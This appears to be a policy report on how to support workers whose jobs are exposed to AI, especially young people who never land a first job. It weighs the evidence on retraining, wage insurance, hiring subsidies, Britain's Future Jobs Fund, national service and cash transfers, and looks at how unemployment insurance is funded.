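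### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

The most encouraging recent result comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compares people who took WIOA courses with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter in earnings before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

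A gain of $12,000 a year is somewhat doubtful, because similar courses showed no benefit in a randomised trial. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may pick the people most likely to do well. In an August 2025 version of the study, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) limit the sample to people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three quarters after it. This excludes anyone who trained and then found no work, as well as anyone who had never worked. The researchers could also use only the minority of records that included occupations.

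Both results may still be right for their own periods. Unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012, when most people entered the trial, and employers could choose among experienced applicants. The August 2025 version attributes most of the gains to the recent years when labour was scarcest, and suggests that a certificate helps more when firms have fewer applicants to choose from. If so, courses are less likely to help during a hiring slowdown, when the most people need them.

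That version also found that workers from exposed jobs who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who trained for more general work. "Learn to use AI" may therefore be worse advice than it sounds, at least for people who use job centres, though most of the courses in the data predate today's AI systems.

### Would it work at the start of a career?

Younger workers have an advantage in retraining. In the 2012 study of TAA, younger participants lost the most at first but had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, while older participants were still behind at the end of the fourth. A 23-year-old has longer to earn back the cost of a course. If she is out of work, she also gives up little pay to take it, which matters because forgone pay was the main cost of training in the Workforce Investment Act trial.

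The dislocated-worker stream of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) generally requires that a person has lost a job. WIOA's adult stream is open to anyone over 18, but when money is short, job centres can give priority to people on low incomes or public assistance. A graduate who lives with well-off parents and has never had a professional job would probably wait a long time for a place.

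Another course may also do little for someone who has just finished 16 years of education. If the Stanford economists are right that AI mainly replaces written-down knowledge, a classroom course would mostly teach what AI already supplies, and little of the tacit knowledge that people pick up on the job.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) finds some support for this in American pay data up to June 2026. It compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5%. That premium has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, while the premium for an extra year of experience has risen by about 0.26 points for people three years into their working lives.

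These changes are small. For a worker who would earn $40,000 without a degree, four years of college used to add about $14,000 to annual pay and would now add about $12,800. The study counts all years since leaving school as experience, whether or not the person was working, and its pay data cover only people with jobs. Its results suggest that experience is becoming more valuable relative to schooling in exposed occupations, but it doesn't test any training course.

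Work-based training lets people learn by doing the job. A trainee who spends six months closing a client's accounts, for example, learns which invoices to query. Year Up's results are encouraging, but nobody can tell how much of the gain in pay came from the internship rather than the classes, the selection of students or the contacts they made. Its students also had no degrees and most had low incomes, so a professional job raised their pay more than it would raise a typical graduate's. Jacobs and Canedy find that apprenticeships are associated with the best outcomes in WIOA, but warn that the people who get them may differ from other trainees. Apprenticeships made up 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training less than 10%.

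### What to train for

Even in ordinary times, many people train for jobs they don't get. In the Workforce Investment Act trial, only 41% of people who were offered a paid course and trained for a particular occupation found work in it. In Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the figure was 37%. It was more than half for those who trained as health care practitioners and about a third for office and administrative work.

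AI makes it harder to choose what to retrain for, because forecasts of which jobs it will affect have been poor. In 2018 Hyman cited a projection by White House economists that 1.3 million truck drivers would have to compete with self-driving vehicles by 2026. Truck driving is now the most common occupation for people leaving WIOA training, accounting for 16% of them. A careful adviser in 2018 might well have told a truck driver to retrain as a software developer, but young developers are among those who have lost the most work since ChatGPT's release.

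The sector programmes face the same difficulty. The largest gains in the trials came from Year Up and from Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for computing jobs, and both prepared students for work that AI can now partly do. Health care looks safer, but the short health courses led to low-paid jobs and produced no detectable gain. Project Quest's students did well because many trained for up to three years for better jobs, such as nursing.

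A job is less likely to change during a shorter course. Per Scholas raised second-year earnings by 35% in the early 2000s, when it taught computer repair, and by 26% a decade later, when it taught a wider range of computing skills. But the gains in Hyman's study faded only where training was short, so a short course may need repeating. The gains from a longer course may last better if the occupation survives, but workers may waste two or three years if it doesn't.

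Employers can do some of the forecasting of which skills workers will need. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, designs two- to eight-week courses to meet specific requests from firms. It was one of the three providers in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, each of which raised second-year earnings by at least 27%. Katz and colleagues warn that training fitted too closely to one firm can leave workers dependent on it, which is a reason to require a certificate that other firms recognise. The model also depends on firms that want beginners, and there are now fewer of those in the occupations most exposed to AI.

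## Does wage insurance help displaced workers?

Wage insurance seems to have helped older Americans who lost their jobs to imports. Those who could claim it went back to work about three months sooner and earned more over the next four years, and the scheme probably saved the government money. The effects were much weaker in a randomised trial in Canada. Neither scheme would have paid first-time jobseekers, because the payment depends on a previous wage.

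### How the payment works

Wage insurance pays a share of the gap between a worker's old and new pay, for a fixed time and up to a cap. The American version, which offered older workers an alternative to compulsory training, started in 2002 as a pilot within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and became permanent in 2009. Under the rules described in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), the government paid half the gap for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, which could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

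Suppose a 52-year-old machinist on $45,000 loses his job and takes one that pays $35,000. Wage insurance pays him half the $10,000 gap, so he lives on $40,000 a year before tax. The payments stop after two years, when he also reaches the $10,000 cap, and he then has only his $35,000 wage. A mass layoff typically costs experienced men 1.4 years' pay, even in good times. For him that would be $63,000, and the scheme would cover roughly a sixth of it.

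A worker whose pay falls further reaches the cap sooner. If the machinist had earned $60,000 before, half the gap would be $12,500 a year, and he would reach the cap in less than ten months. Workers could also lose money by taking longer to find a job, because the two years began when they found one or when their unemployment insurance (UI) ran out, whichever came first. If the machinist's UI ended in June and he found the $35,000 job in December, he would have 18 months left and would collect $7,500.

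The formula works badly for people at the start of a career, even without the age limit. Suppose the two graduates from the UI example both accept office jobs at $35,000. The woman, who was laid off from a $55,000 job after five months, would get $10,000 over the next year. The man, who was still searching for his first job, would get nothing because his pay has risen from zero, even though he missed out on the same kind of salary that she lost. A café job during college wouldn't help him, since the office job pays more than the café did.

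### Effects on Americans around 50

Hyman and colleagues linked TAA applications to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They compared people laid off just after turning 50, who could claim wage insurance, with people slightly too young to qualify. The two groups should be much alike, except that American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate the two effects, they also looked at workers whose firms had applied for TAA and been turned down. These workers faced the same change in disability rules at 50 but had no wage insurance.

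Two years after the layoff, approved workers just over 50 were earning a share of their old pay that was 7.0 percentage points higher than the share for those just under 50. Among workers whose firms had been turned down, the older group's share was 7.1 points lower. The difference, about 14 points, is the estimated effect of eligibility for wage insurance.

Half of that estimate depends on the assumption that the disability rules would have affected both groups equally. The economists tested this by looking at workers turning 55, when disability benefits become easier to get again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at that age, much as they had for rejected workers at 50.

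In the first two years after the layoff, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. This advantage disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but over the four years they earned $18,260 more, not counting the wage insurance payments. That was about 27% more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. About two thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work. Roughly 80% of people found a job within four years whether or not they were eligible, so wage insurance helped people return to work sooner but did little for those who never found a job.

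The payments were small by comparison, averaging about $5,600 per recipient. Many eligible workers received nothing because they didn't know about the scheme or found jobs that paid too much to qualify. Hyman and colleagues put the likely cost at about $2,970 per eligible worker, plus $149 for administration. The government gained about $10,818 per eligible worker from lower unemployment insurance payments and higher taxes, for a net saving of around $7,700.

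A scheme for all displaced workers would probably save less per person. Slightly over half of the $10,818 saving came from lower UI payments, and people on TAA could draw UI for much longer than the usual 26 weeks. The average worker just under 50 was out of work for almost a year and a half, by which time ordinary UI would have ended, so returning to work a quarter earlier would often save no UI. On these figures, though, the extra tax revenue would still have covered the wage insurance payments.

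The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated reduction in time out of work was one quarter, with a margin of error from about three weeks to five months. A standard job-search model using the scheme's rules predicted a reduction of about half a quarter. The main sample includes only firms where the economists expected many workers to use the scheme, about half of those approved. Stricter and looser versions of that restriction gave earnings gains of between $12,000 and $22,000. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, also found that more people worked in the short run, but suggested that the long-run effects might be similar to those of TAA training.

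### Why the Canadian trial did worse

In the mid-1990s Canada tested wage insurance in a randomised trial, the Earnings Supplement Project. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) reports the results. The researchers enrolled 8,144 displaced workers at job centres in five places and offered the supplement to a random half.

| | American scheme from 2009 | Canadian trial |
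|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap paid | 50% | 75% |
| Cap | $10,000 in total, over two years | C$250 a week, for up to two years |
| Who could get it | People aged 50 or over who lost work to imports | People who had worked continuously for at least three years |
| Deadline for finding a job | No fixed date, but waiting too long reduced the payments | 26 weeks, and the job had to be full-time |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher in the first two years | 4.4 points more people in full-time work within six months |
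| Effect on earnings | About 27% higher over four years | 4.6% lower at 15 months |
| Effect on public finances | Saving of about $7,700 per eligible worker | Cost of C$1,340 per person offered it, before extra tax |

The 26-week deadline for finding a job explains much of the weak response to the Canadian supplement. Six in ten people offered the supplement did not find a job in time, and only two in ten ever received a payment. In the American study, over 30% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline until 2009, and few people received payments then either.

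The more generous rate might explain why earnings fell, but the deadline doesn't. Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 can choose between jobs at $40,000 and $34,000. If the government pays half the gap between her old and new pay, she gets $45,000 in total from the first job and $42,000 from the second. At 75%, she gets $47,500 or $46,000. The lower-paid job then leaves her only $1,500 a year worse off, and she might take it because it is closer to home or available now. Workers in the trial's focus groups said the supplement had not made them search harder or sooner, but had let them consider lower-paid work.

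Recipients of the Canadian supplement collected an average of C$8,705 over 64 weeks. But across everyone offered it, the average gain over the first 15 months was only C$569, against a public cost of C$1,340. The difference of about C$770 roughly matches the wages that people gave up.

The Canadian comparison is more trustworthy than the American one. The Canadian researchers assigned the offer at random, so the groups should differ only by chance, whereas the American estimate needs an adjustment for disability benefits that doubles it. But most people could not use the scheme that the Canadian trial tested. A new scheme without a tight deadline would probably do better, though a 27% gain in earnings would be surprising.

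Germany's experience supports the view that small rules matter. Its scheme for workers aged 50 or over paid half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but people had to apply before they started the new job. According to Hyman and colleagues, when researchers told unemployed people about the scheme, more of them knew about it but hardly any more used it. Workers also had trouble getting approval for jobs that no collective agreement covered, which made the scheme harder to use for people moving into sectors where unions are weakest.

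### Litan's plans and the cost of a general scheme

Economists have proposed wage insurance in the United States since the 1980s. Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, co-wrote one of the early proposals in 1986. Litan (2016), in *Wage insurance*, presented it as a way to help the middle class that both parties could support. It would have supplemented unemployment insurance (UI), according to Brookings (2016).

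In 2026 Litan turned to AI. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* describes a scheme to protect workers from the disruption AI causes and sets out its cost. *The Economist* also called for public wage insurance in a May 2026 cover story, according to The Sling, which presents such proposals as a way to fill a gap that progressives have left in AI policy.

American figures suggest that a general scheme might cost roughly $7 billion a year before any savings. About 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced from 2023 to 2025, and the estimate assumes that half of them took lower-paid jobs and claimed the old average of $5,600. It is probably too high for a scheme with the old rules, since some displaced people find no job, and too low for one with a more generous cap. A jobseeker's allowance for first-time jobseekers might cost a similar amount, $7.9 billion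 a year, but wage insurance would pay them nothing.

A general wage insurance scheme would spare officials from deciding whether AI caused a layoff, since they would need to know only the person's old and new pay. But wage insurance only makes sense while there are jobs to take. *Resilient by Design* proposes it, along with longer unemployment benefits and retraining, for workers displaced by AI if the rise in unemployment is short-lived. If AI caused lasting mass joblessness, the paper would put more weight on a guaranteed income.

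### Worse jobs and lower wages

The American study found little sign to support the objection that wage insurance encourages people to settle for bad jobs and leaves them stuck there when the payments stop. Eligible workers' first new jobs paid no less and lasted no less time than those of ineligible workers, and were at firms of similar age and size. Hyman and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Workers were willing to accept lower pay, but they also returned to work sooner, and pay offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work.

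The study is less reassuring for a 25-year-old because it measures the effect on people around 50, most of whom have had their years of rapid pay growth. People who graduate in a recession earn less for years, largely because they start at low-paying firms, so a subsidy that makes such firms more attractive could harm young workers more than older ones. It could also help them more. Hyman and colleagues found no increase in moves to new industries, but suggest that younger workers might respond more because they have longer to benefit from new skills. If the government paid a falling share of the gap between old and new wages over the two years, as Voyer suggests, workers would have more reason to keep looking for better-paid jobs and would face a smaller drop in income at the end.

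Another objection is that the money may end up with employers who pay low wages. Suppose a firm knows that the machinist has wage insurance and cuts its offer from $35,000 to $33,000. His top-up rises from $5,000 to $6,000, so the firm saves $2,000 while he loses only $1,000 and taxpayers cover the other $1,000. This was unlikely in the American scheme, because fewer than 0.3% of people making new UI claims were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were and weren't involved in the payments. If millions of people were insured, firms could expect many applicants to have a top-up and might offer lower wages.

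Some supporters see wage insurance's benefit to employers as an advantage. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* argues that it would offset the cost of hiring and training people from other industries. That argument is reasonable for a machinist who moves into hospital maintenance and needs six months to learn the work, but weaker if he takes a job he could do on the first day.

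Wage insurance could hurt entry-level workers even if it helps the machinist. Participants in the Canadian focus groups said the supplement let them consider entry-level jobs, in their own field or another. An employer choosing between a beginner and someone with 20 years' experience, both willing to work for $35,000, may well pick the experienced applicant. If wages in such jobs also fell because many applicants had a top-up, beginners would earn less and have no top-up. None of the studies measures these effects, and the American scheme was too small for them to show.

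### Do the highest earners gain most?

Payments rise with the old wage, so two people in the same job can receive very different amounts. If one used to earn $60,000 and the other $34,000, and both now earn $30,000, then under the American rules the first gets $10,000 and the second gets $4,000 over two years. Supporters can reply that this is how insurance works, since the first person has lost more. That reply is weaker if taxpayers fund the scheme and the workers have paid no premiums.

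Workers approved for the American scheme had earned about $45,000 a year on average before the layoff, and only 17% had a degree, so it did not go mainly to high earners. The $50,000 ceiling on pay in the new job excluded people who were still earning a good salary. The scheme's effect did not vary detectably by education, race or sex.

AI would make the earnings ceiling harder to set. A software developer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would get nothing under the old rules, although she had lost more than the machinist's whole salary. Raising the ceiling to $100,000 would cover her, but it would also move public money towards people who had earned far more than most taxpayers. A compromise would be to raise the ceiling and keep the $10,000 cap, which would give her a fifth of one year's loss.

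Voyer raises the related problem that some of the money pays people for what they would have done anyway. Paying only people who have been out of work for a long time would avoid some of this waste, but by then their job prospects may have suffered. How much the waste matters depends on whether the government wants to get people back to work sooner or to compensate them for a loss they did nothing to cause. A payment to someone who would have taken the same job anyway achieves only the second aim.

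Compensation is also the best argument for including people at the start of their careers, and a government could include them by using a fixed benchmark instead of the old wage. Another Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, paid people who found full-time work within a year half the gap between their earnings and such a benchmark. Hyman and colleagues report that it raised employment and earnings and paid for itself. With a benchmark of $45,000, the graduate who never got a first professional job would receive $5,000 a year in his $35,000 office job, the same amount as the machinist. He would still need someone to hire him, and a subsidy paid to the employer addresses that more directly.

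## What can be done for people who never get the first job?

Most of the measures that don't depend on past earnings give people a job. A government can pay an employer to hire a beginner, pay for a training place, or create the job itself. The best evidence comes from Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which paid for six-month jobs for unemployed, mostly young people between 2009 and 2011. Two years after starting, young participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in ordinary work than similar people who had not taken part. American reformers are now calling for a large expansion of national service, but there is little evidence on whether a year of service raises later pay.

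### Paying employers to hire beginners

The main failing of hiring subsidies is that governments pay for hires that would have happened anyway. Suppose the firms in a city would hire 100 school-leavers this year without a subsidy and 120 with a subsidy of $5,000 per hire. The government pays for all 120, or $600,000, so each of the 20 extra jobs costs it $30,000.

Some of the 20 may also have taken jobs that would have gone to other people. *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012), an evaluation by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, cites guidance that about 45% of the extra time people spend in subsidised jobs displaces work others would have done. The department calls that figure very uncertain, but if it is right, the city has gained 11 jobs at about $55,000 each.

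A government can cut the waste by subsidising hiring only when a firm's headcount grows. But a firm that replaces departing juniors instead of leaving their posts empty would get nothing, even though a subsidy ought to reward this if the problem is a hiring freeze. Subsidising only the hiring of long-term unemployed people also saves money, but the help comes late.

AI could greatly increase the subsidy needed to get a firm to hire an entry-level worker. If a junior analyst costs a firm $60,000 a year and does $52,000 worth of work that its software can't do, an $8,000 subsidy covers the difference. If the software improves and leaves her only $25,000 worth of work, the firm needs $35,000. Few governments would pay a private employer that much for one hire.

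### Apprenticeships and short placements

An apprentice learns a trade while working, usually for reduced pay, and finishes with a certificate that other employers recognise. The employer loses money on her at first and hopes she stays long enough to earn it back. An accountancy trainee might cost $45,000 in her first year and do $40,000 worth of bookkeeping, so the firm loses $5,000. If software does the bookkeeping and her work is worth only $25,000, the firm loses $20,000. A public grant of $15,000 would bring the loss back down to $5,000.

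Such a grant won't persuade a firm that doesn't expect to need another accountant in three years. Apprenticeships depend on employers offering places, and employers have the least reason to offer them when they are hiring few beginners. Even Year Up, an American program whose classes and internships raised young people's earnings by about a third, had to find a host firm for every student.

Short placements are much cheaper. Britain's Sector-based Work Academy Programme combines brief training, work experience and a job interview over up to six weeks. The Department for Work and Pensions opens it to unemployed people from the first day of a benefit claim. According to *SWAPs is for keeps despite questions over its success*, an article in the education newspaper FE Week, the department's evaluation found that the scheme raised the chance of starting a job by 12.5%. Participants earned about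 £1,400 more, and within two years the taxpayer got back £1.83 for every pound spent. The effects were largest for older people and those who had been claiming for 13 to 24 months, so a new graduate might gain less.

Many participants got less than the scheme promised. FE Week reports that researchers found few had been offered a placement and some had no interview at the end. Employers with no vacancies have little reason to interview anyone. Most participants said the scheme took two weeks or less.

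### Britain's Future Jobs Fund

A youth guarantee promises every young person an offer of some kind by a deadline. The European Union's version, from 2013, calls on governments to offer a job, further education, an apprenticeship or a traineeship within four months of someone leaving education or losing work. It requires no past earnings, so people who have never had a job can qualify. But its value depends on the quality of the offers, and an official can meet the deadline with a poor course.

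Britain introduced its own Young Person's Guarantee in January 2010, for people who had been claiming benefit for about six months. They could choose training, help with self-employment, community work or a job from the Future Jobs Fund, which had started three months earlier. The Fund paid organisations up to £6,500 for each job they created. The job had to last at least six months, for at least 25 hours a week, and pay at least the minimum wage. It also had to benefit the local community and be one that would not otherwise have existed. In 18 months, 481 organisations, most of them public bodies or charities, created just over 105,000 jobs.

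DWP compared participants aged 20 to 24 with similar benefit claimants aged 25 to 29. In the first six months, participants spent 45 fewer days in unsubsidised jobs than the comparison group because they were working in the jobs the scheme had created. Over the next 18 months they spent 57 more, for a net gain of only 12 days after two years. By then the employment gap had held steady at 11 percentage points in participants' favour for about seven months, so the gain was probably still growing when the study ended.

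The evaluation is good, though it wasn't a randomised trial. People volunteered for the Fund, so they may have been keener to work than the comparison group in ways that benefit records don't show. But the comparison group spent 126 more days on average on other government employment programmes, so the study measures what the Fund added to the help people would normally have had. The participants also weren't all beginners, since more than a third had been in work two years earlier.

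The Fund did not pay for itself, even on the department's most optimistic assumptions. The government recovered about half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. Whether the remaining cost was justified depends partly on the value of the work and on how many of the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else.

| Assumption | Net cost to government, per participant | Net gain to society, per participant |
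|---|---|---|
| Baseline | £3,100 | £7,750 |
| The work done in the subsidised jobs had no value | £3,100 | £4,650 |
| Some jobs came at other people's expense | £4,300 | £5,350 |
| The employment gain lasts two more years | £1,950 | £11,850 |
| Most pessimistic combination | £4,300 | £1,100 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the scheme and of recruiting and training the participants. About £2,400 of the baseline gain to society comes from assuming that an extra pound matters more to a participant than to the average taxpayer. Employers gained because they received both the payment and the work. Participants were about £1,600 better off in cash.

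The government that took office in May 2010 stopped the Future Jobs Fund within weeks, before anyone could measure its results. According to NIESR's comment *The Future Jobs Fund* (2012), ministers had dismissed the Fund as a waste of money, but its effect on employment was very large for a scheme of this kind. NIESR, the research institute that had reviewed the department's methods, also says the government shouldn't necessarily bring the Fund back in its old form.

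### The case for national service

In September 2026 Sperling and Waldman proposed a similar remedy for the United States, with national service as the employer. They describe a Catch-22 in which experience and judgement make a worker harder to replace with AI, but young people can get them only by being hired, and employers are hiring few beginners. A year spent tutoring in a poorly funded school or working in disaster relief would give young people experience to put on a CV and practice in solving problems and dealing with people. It would also reduce the number of applicants for entry-level jobs.

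Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, and Waldman want Washington to start before the evidence on AI is settled, because the damage from a weak first job market can last for decades. They also think service would give young people a sense of purpose while their career paths are uncertain. As a precedent they cite the pandemic, when cities hired young people without degrees to trace Covid contacts and then kept adding other health tasks. Some of those temporary jobs led to careers.

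Any expansion of national service would start from about 75,000 places a year in AmeriCorps, the federal service programme, and its sister schemes. That is roughly one place for every eight of the 608,000 Americans who were looking for a first job in November 2026. The number has hardly changed since 2008, when the Corporation for National and Community Service's *Still Serving* put AmeriCorps at more than 75,000 members a year. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that funds service schemes, reports a lower estimate of about 65,000 full-time places and says that proposed federal cuts would have removed at least 30,000.

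Sperling and Waldman would expand service modestly now and build the means to expand it quickly if the job market worsens. Britain's Future Jobs Fund suggests that fast growth is possible. It placed 480 people in its first month and 12,080 in its sixth.

They are too generous in calling the expansion a "no-regrets" solution, because someone who would have found an ordinary job within three months loses by spending a year in service first. British participants needed about 20 months to make up the ordinary work they had missed. The risk is small for people who have searched for six months without success, but larger for a new graduate in her first month of looking.

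### What a service year does for later work

There is much more evidence about what former members think of AmeriCorps than about what they earn. Bennett (2026), who leads the advocacy group Service Year Alliance, reports that 87% of more than 2,000 alumni said they gained skills that prepared them for work. AmeriCorps (2024) summarises eleven studies of its alumni and older volunteers, most based on surveys or interviews. Its account of career benefits does not estimate the effect on earnings.

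*Still Serving* makes a better comparison, following more than 2,000 people who joined AmeriCorps in 1999–2000 and others who had shown an interest in service but never enrolled. Eight years later, 46% of those from the main AmeriCorps programme worked in fields such as education, social work and government, against 33% of the comparison group. The two groups had similar levels of education. The programme evidently steers people towards public service, but that may not raise their pay, since some public service jobs pay poorly.

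Service can break the Catch-22 only if employers count it as experience. For *Does National Service Experience Improve a Young Person's Job Prospects?*, CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, sent fictitious applications for 2,010 administrative and sales jobs in Chicago and Boston. One in five led to a response from an interested employer, split evenly between applicants with and without AmeriCorps service. Having a degree mattered far more than service, which slightly improved the odds of a response among applicants with the same level of education.

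Employers who had pledged to recruit former members were more interested, moving 17% of applicants with AmeriCorps service on to an interview, compared with 7% of other applicants. This part of the experiment covered only 69 jobs, but it suggests that a service year might help more if the government also signed up employers to make this pledge. The AmeriCorps summary cites the same research as evidence of employers' enthusiasm but leaves out the main result.

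Maryland runs a newer scheme with higher pay. Members work for a public body, charity or service-minded business for about nine and a half months, earning at least $15 an hour and receiving $6,000 if they finish. Dietz, Spreen and colleagues (2026), in *Maryland Corps / Service Year Option Impact Evaluation Report*, compared the first two classes with similar people in the region, drawn from the official household survey. Six months after finishing, 64.4% of members had a job, against 55.7% of the comparison group. Employed members earned $26.79 an hour, against $22.29 for employed people in the comparison group.

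Neither gap is statistically significant at the usual level, and the wage gap could easily be chance. The share working or at college did not change significantly either. Only 324 members, fewer than half of the two classes, answered the follow-up survey, and people who volunteer for a service year may be more determined than those who don't. The results are encouraging for a scheme in its first two years, but they don't yet show whether service raises pay.

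The only evidence on lifetime earnings comes from a very different kind of service, the Civilian Conservation Corps, which sent about three million poor young men to work in forests and parks during the Depression. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, Aizer, Early and colleagues traced roughly 25,000 of them from Colorado and New Mexico and compared those who served longer with those who left sooner. A year in the Corps raised lifetime earnings by 5.2% and added about a year of life, but did not improve employment or wages in the short run.

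This is a reason to be wary of judging a service year by its first few months, as the Maryland study has to. But many of the men arrived undernourished and with little schooling, and the camps fed them, treated their illnesses and gave them lessons. Aizer and colleagues think better health and education, and moves to richer places, explain much of the gain. A healthy graduate living with her parents has less to gain from any of these.

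### How much to pay, and how many places

Low pay limits who can afford to serve. Squadron's *A First Job Guarantee* proposes that states offer everyone between 18 and 25 a year of public service at $25 an hour, with a $10,000 investment bond for those who stay in the state until they are 35. With the 25% he allows for benefits, a full-time place would cost about $65,000 before the bond. A place on Maryland's minimum terms, at 35 hours a week, would cost about $27,500, not counting supervision. Providing a place for each of the 608,000 first-time jobseekers would cost roughly $17 billion a year at Maryland's rate and $40 billion at Squadron's.

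Higher pay opens the scheme to people whose parents can't support them, but it also attracts people who would have found work anyway. At $52,000 a year, a service job would compete with many private first jobs, and the government would again be paying for employment it had not created. Offering places first to people who have already searched for work for several months would limit this.

Plans to expand national service far exceed the available funding. Congress.wiki's *ACTION for National Service Act* (2026), an unofficial summary of a Senate bill, describes a goal of one million participants a year by 2036, but the goal isn't binding and any rise in members' pay would depend on the funds available. Squadron thinks waiting for Congress is pointless, and admits that no existing interest group would lobby for his plan. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar argues for creating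 public jobs as fast as AI eliminates others.

At least one AI company has begun its own pilot. Anthropic's *Claude Corps* describes a plan to place 1,000 people with American non-profits for a year, on a salary of $85,000. Anthropic has committed an initial $150 million, or $150,000 a place, to cover salaries, training, support and the use of its AI. Applicants must be over 18 and have less than two years of full-time work experience, but they don't need a degree. The first group of 100 was due to start in October 2026.

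Claude Corps's design and pay make it a test of whether beginners can get ahead by learning to use AI on the job. It has one place for every 600 first-time jobseekers. Its high salary will also attract many strong applicants who would have done well elsewhere, so the fellows' later success alone will prove little. Choosing fellows by lottery from the qualified applicants would give a much clearer answer.

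### Cash instead of a job

Unconditional cash requires no employer, supervisor or proof of a job search, so it also reaches people who can't work 35 hours a week because they are ill or caring for someone. In one of the largest recent American trials, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 were about 2 percentage points less likely to be working than those who received $50, and they worked a little over an hour less each week. Their food security improved and their stress fell in the first year, but these gains faded.

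The money relieved hardship for a time. It did not lead to a mass exit from work, but it didn't get more people into jobs either. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and many already had work, so the trial provides little evidence of how a first-time jobseeker would respond.

Cash can't give people work experience. Dyson's *The case for Universal Basic…Service!* argues that income alone also doesn't replace the identity and meaning people get from work, and calls for expanding paid service immediately. The officials who planned the Civilian Conservation Corps in the 1930s similarly thought that work would do the unemployed more good than cash and keep young men out of trouble.

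The choice depends on how much work AI leaves for people to do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI could do every economically valuable task, only redistributing capital or the income from it would reduce inequality for long. Experience would then be worth little in the job market. But in the scenario where AI remains a tool, human work keeps a stable share of the economy's income, and helping people get a first job still makes sense.

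A year of the trial's payments would cost $12,000 a person, against about $27,500 for a Maryland service place. The extra $15,500 for a service place would pay off if it raised a person's earnings by about $1,550 a year for ten years, or 3% of a $50,000 salary. The value of her work for the school or food bank would lower that threshold. For someone who has searched for six months and can work full-time, the service job looks like the better choice, though no one has yet run a trial to test this.

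## Who should pay for the protection?

American employers pay for unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, though their workers probably bear much of the cost in lower wages. A firm's tax goes up when it lays people off, but not when it stops hiring. Members of Congress and some AI executives have proposed taxing AI to pay for new support, but none of their plans has passed. A small tax on every job could pay for basic help to first-time jobseekers, and officials wouldn't have to define AI to collect it. Taxes on profits and capital would matter more if AI reduced the total that workers earn.

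### How employers pay for unemployment insurance

Employers pay federal and state payroll taxes for UI. The federal tax is nominally 6.0% of the first $7,000 that each employee earns in a year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Tax Topic*, a credit for employers who pay their state taxes on time normally cuts this to 0.6%, or $42 per employee. The federal tax covers the cost of running the system, half of extended benefits when unemployment is high, and loans to states that can't pay their benefits. State taxes pay for the ordinary benefits. Only three states, Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, also collect contributions from workers, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

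Each state sets its own unemployment insurance tax rates and taxable wage base, the part of each employee's annual pay that it taxes. In January 2026 the base ranged from $7,000 in California, Florida and a few other states to $78,200 in Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. A low base makes low-paid and short-term workers relatively expensive to employ. A new employer in California typically pays 3.4% of the first $7,000, or $238 per person. That is 1.7% of a shop assistant's pay of $14,000 a year, but 0.17% of an engineer's pay of $140,000. If three people fill the same shop job in one year and each earns at least $7,000, the shop pays $238 for each of them.

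### Ten layoffs or ten unfilled posts

States also use experience rating, which sets an employer's UI tax by how many of its former workers have drawn benefits. Minnesota Unemployment Insurance's *Tax rates* describes a simple version. The state divides the benefits it has paid to a firm's workers over four years by the firm's taxable wages over the same period. The result, up to a maximum of 8.9%, is the firm's experience rate. Every employer also pays a base rate, which is 0.4% in 2026, and the state taxes the first $44,000 of each person's pay.

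Suppose the accountancy firm with ten juniors on $50,000 also has 30 senior staff and no recent claims. If it lays off the juniors and each draws about $480 a week for 20 weeks, the state pays out $96,000. In the first year that these claims count, the firm's taxable wages over the previous four years total about $6.6 million, so its experience rate rises from zero to 1.45%. That costs the firm $19,200 for its 30 remaining staff that year. The claims stay in the calculation for four years, during which the firm pays about $86,000, or roughly nine tenths of what its former juniors received.

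Now suppose the firm lets its juniors leave for other jobs and replaces none of them. Nobody claims benefits, so its experience rate stays at zero. It also saves about $2,200 a year, because it no longer pays the base rate and the federal tax on ten people.

Without experience rating, firms that keep their staff would pay for those that lay people off every winter. But when AI can do junior work, experience rating gives employers another reason to prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs.

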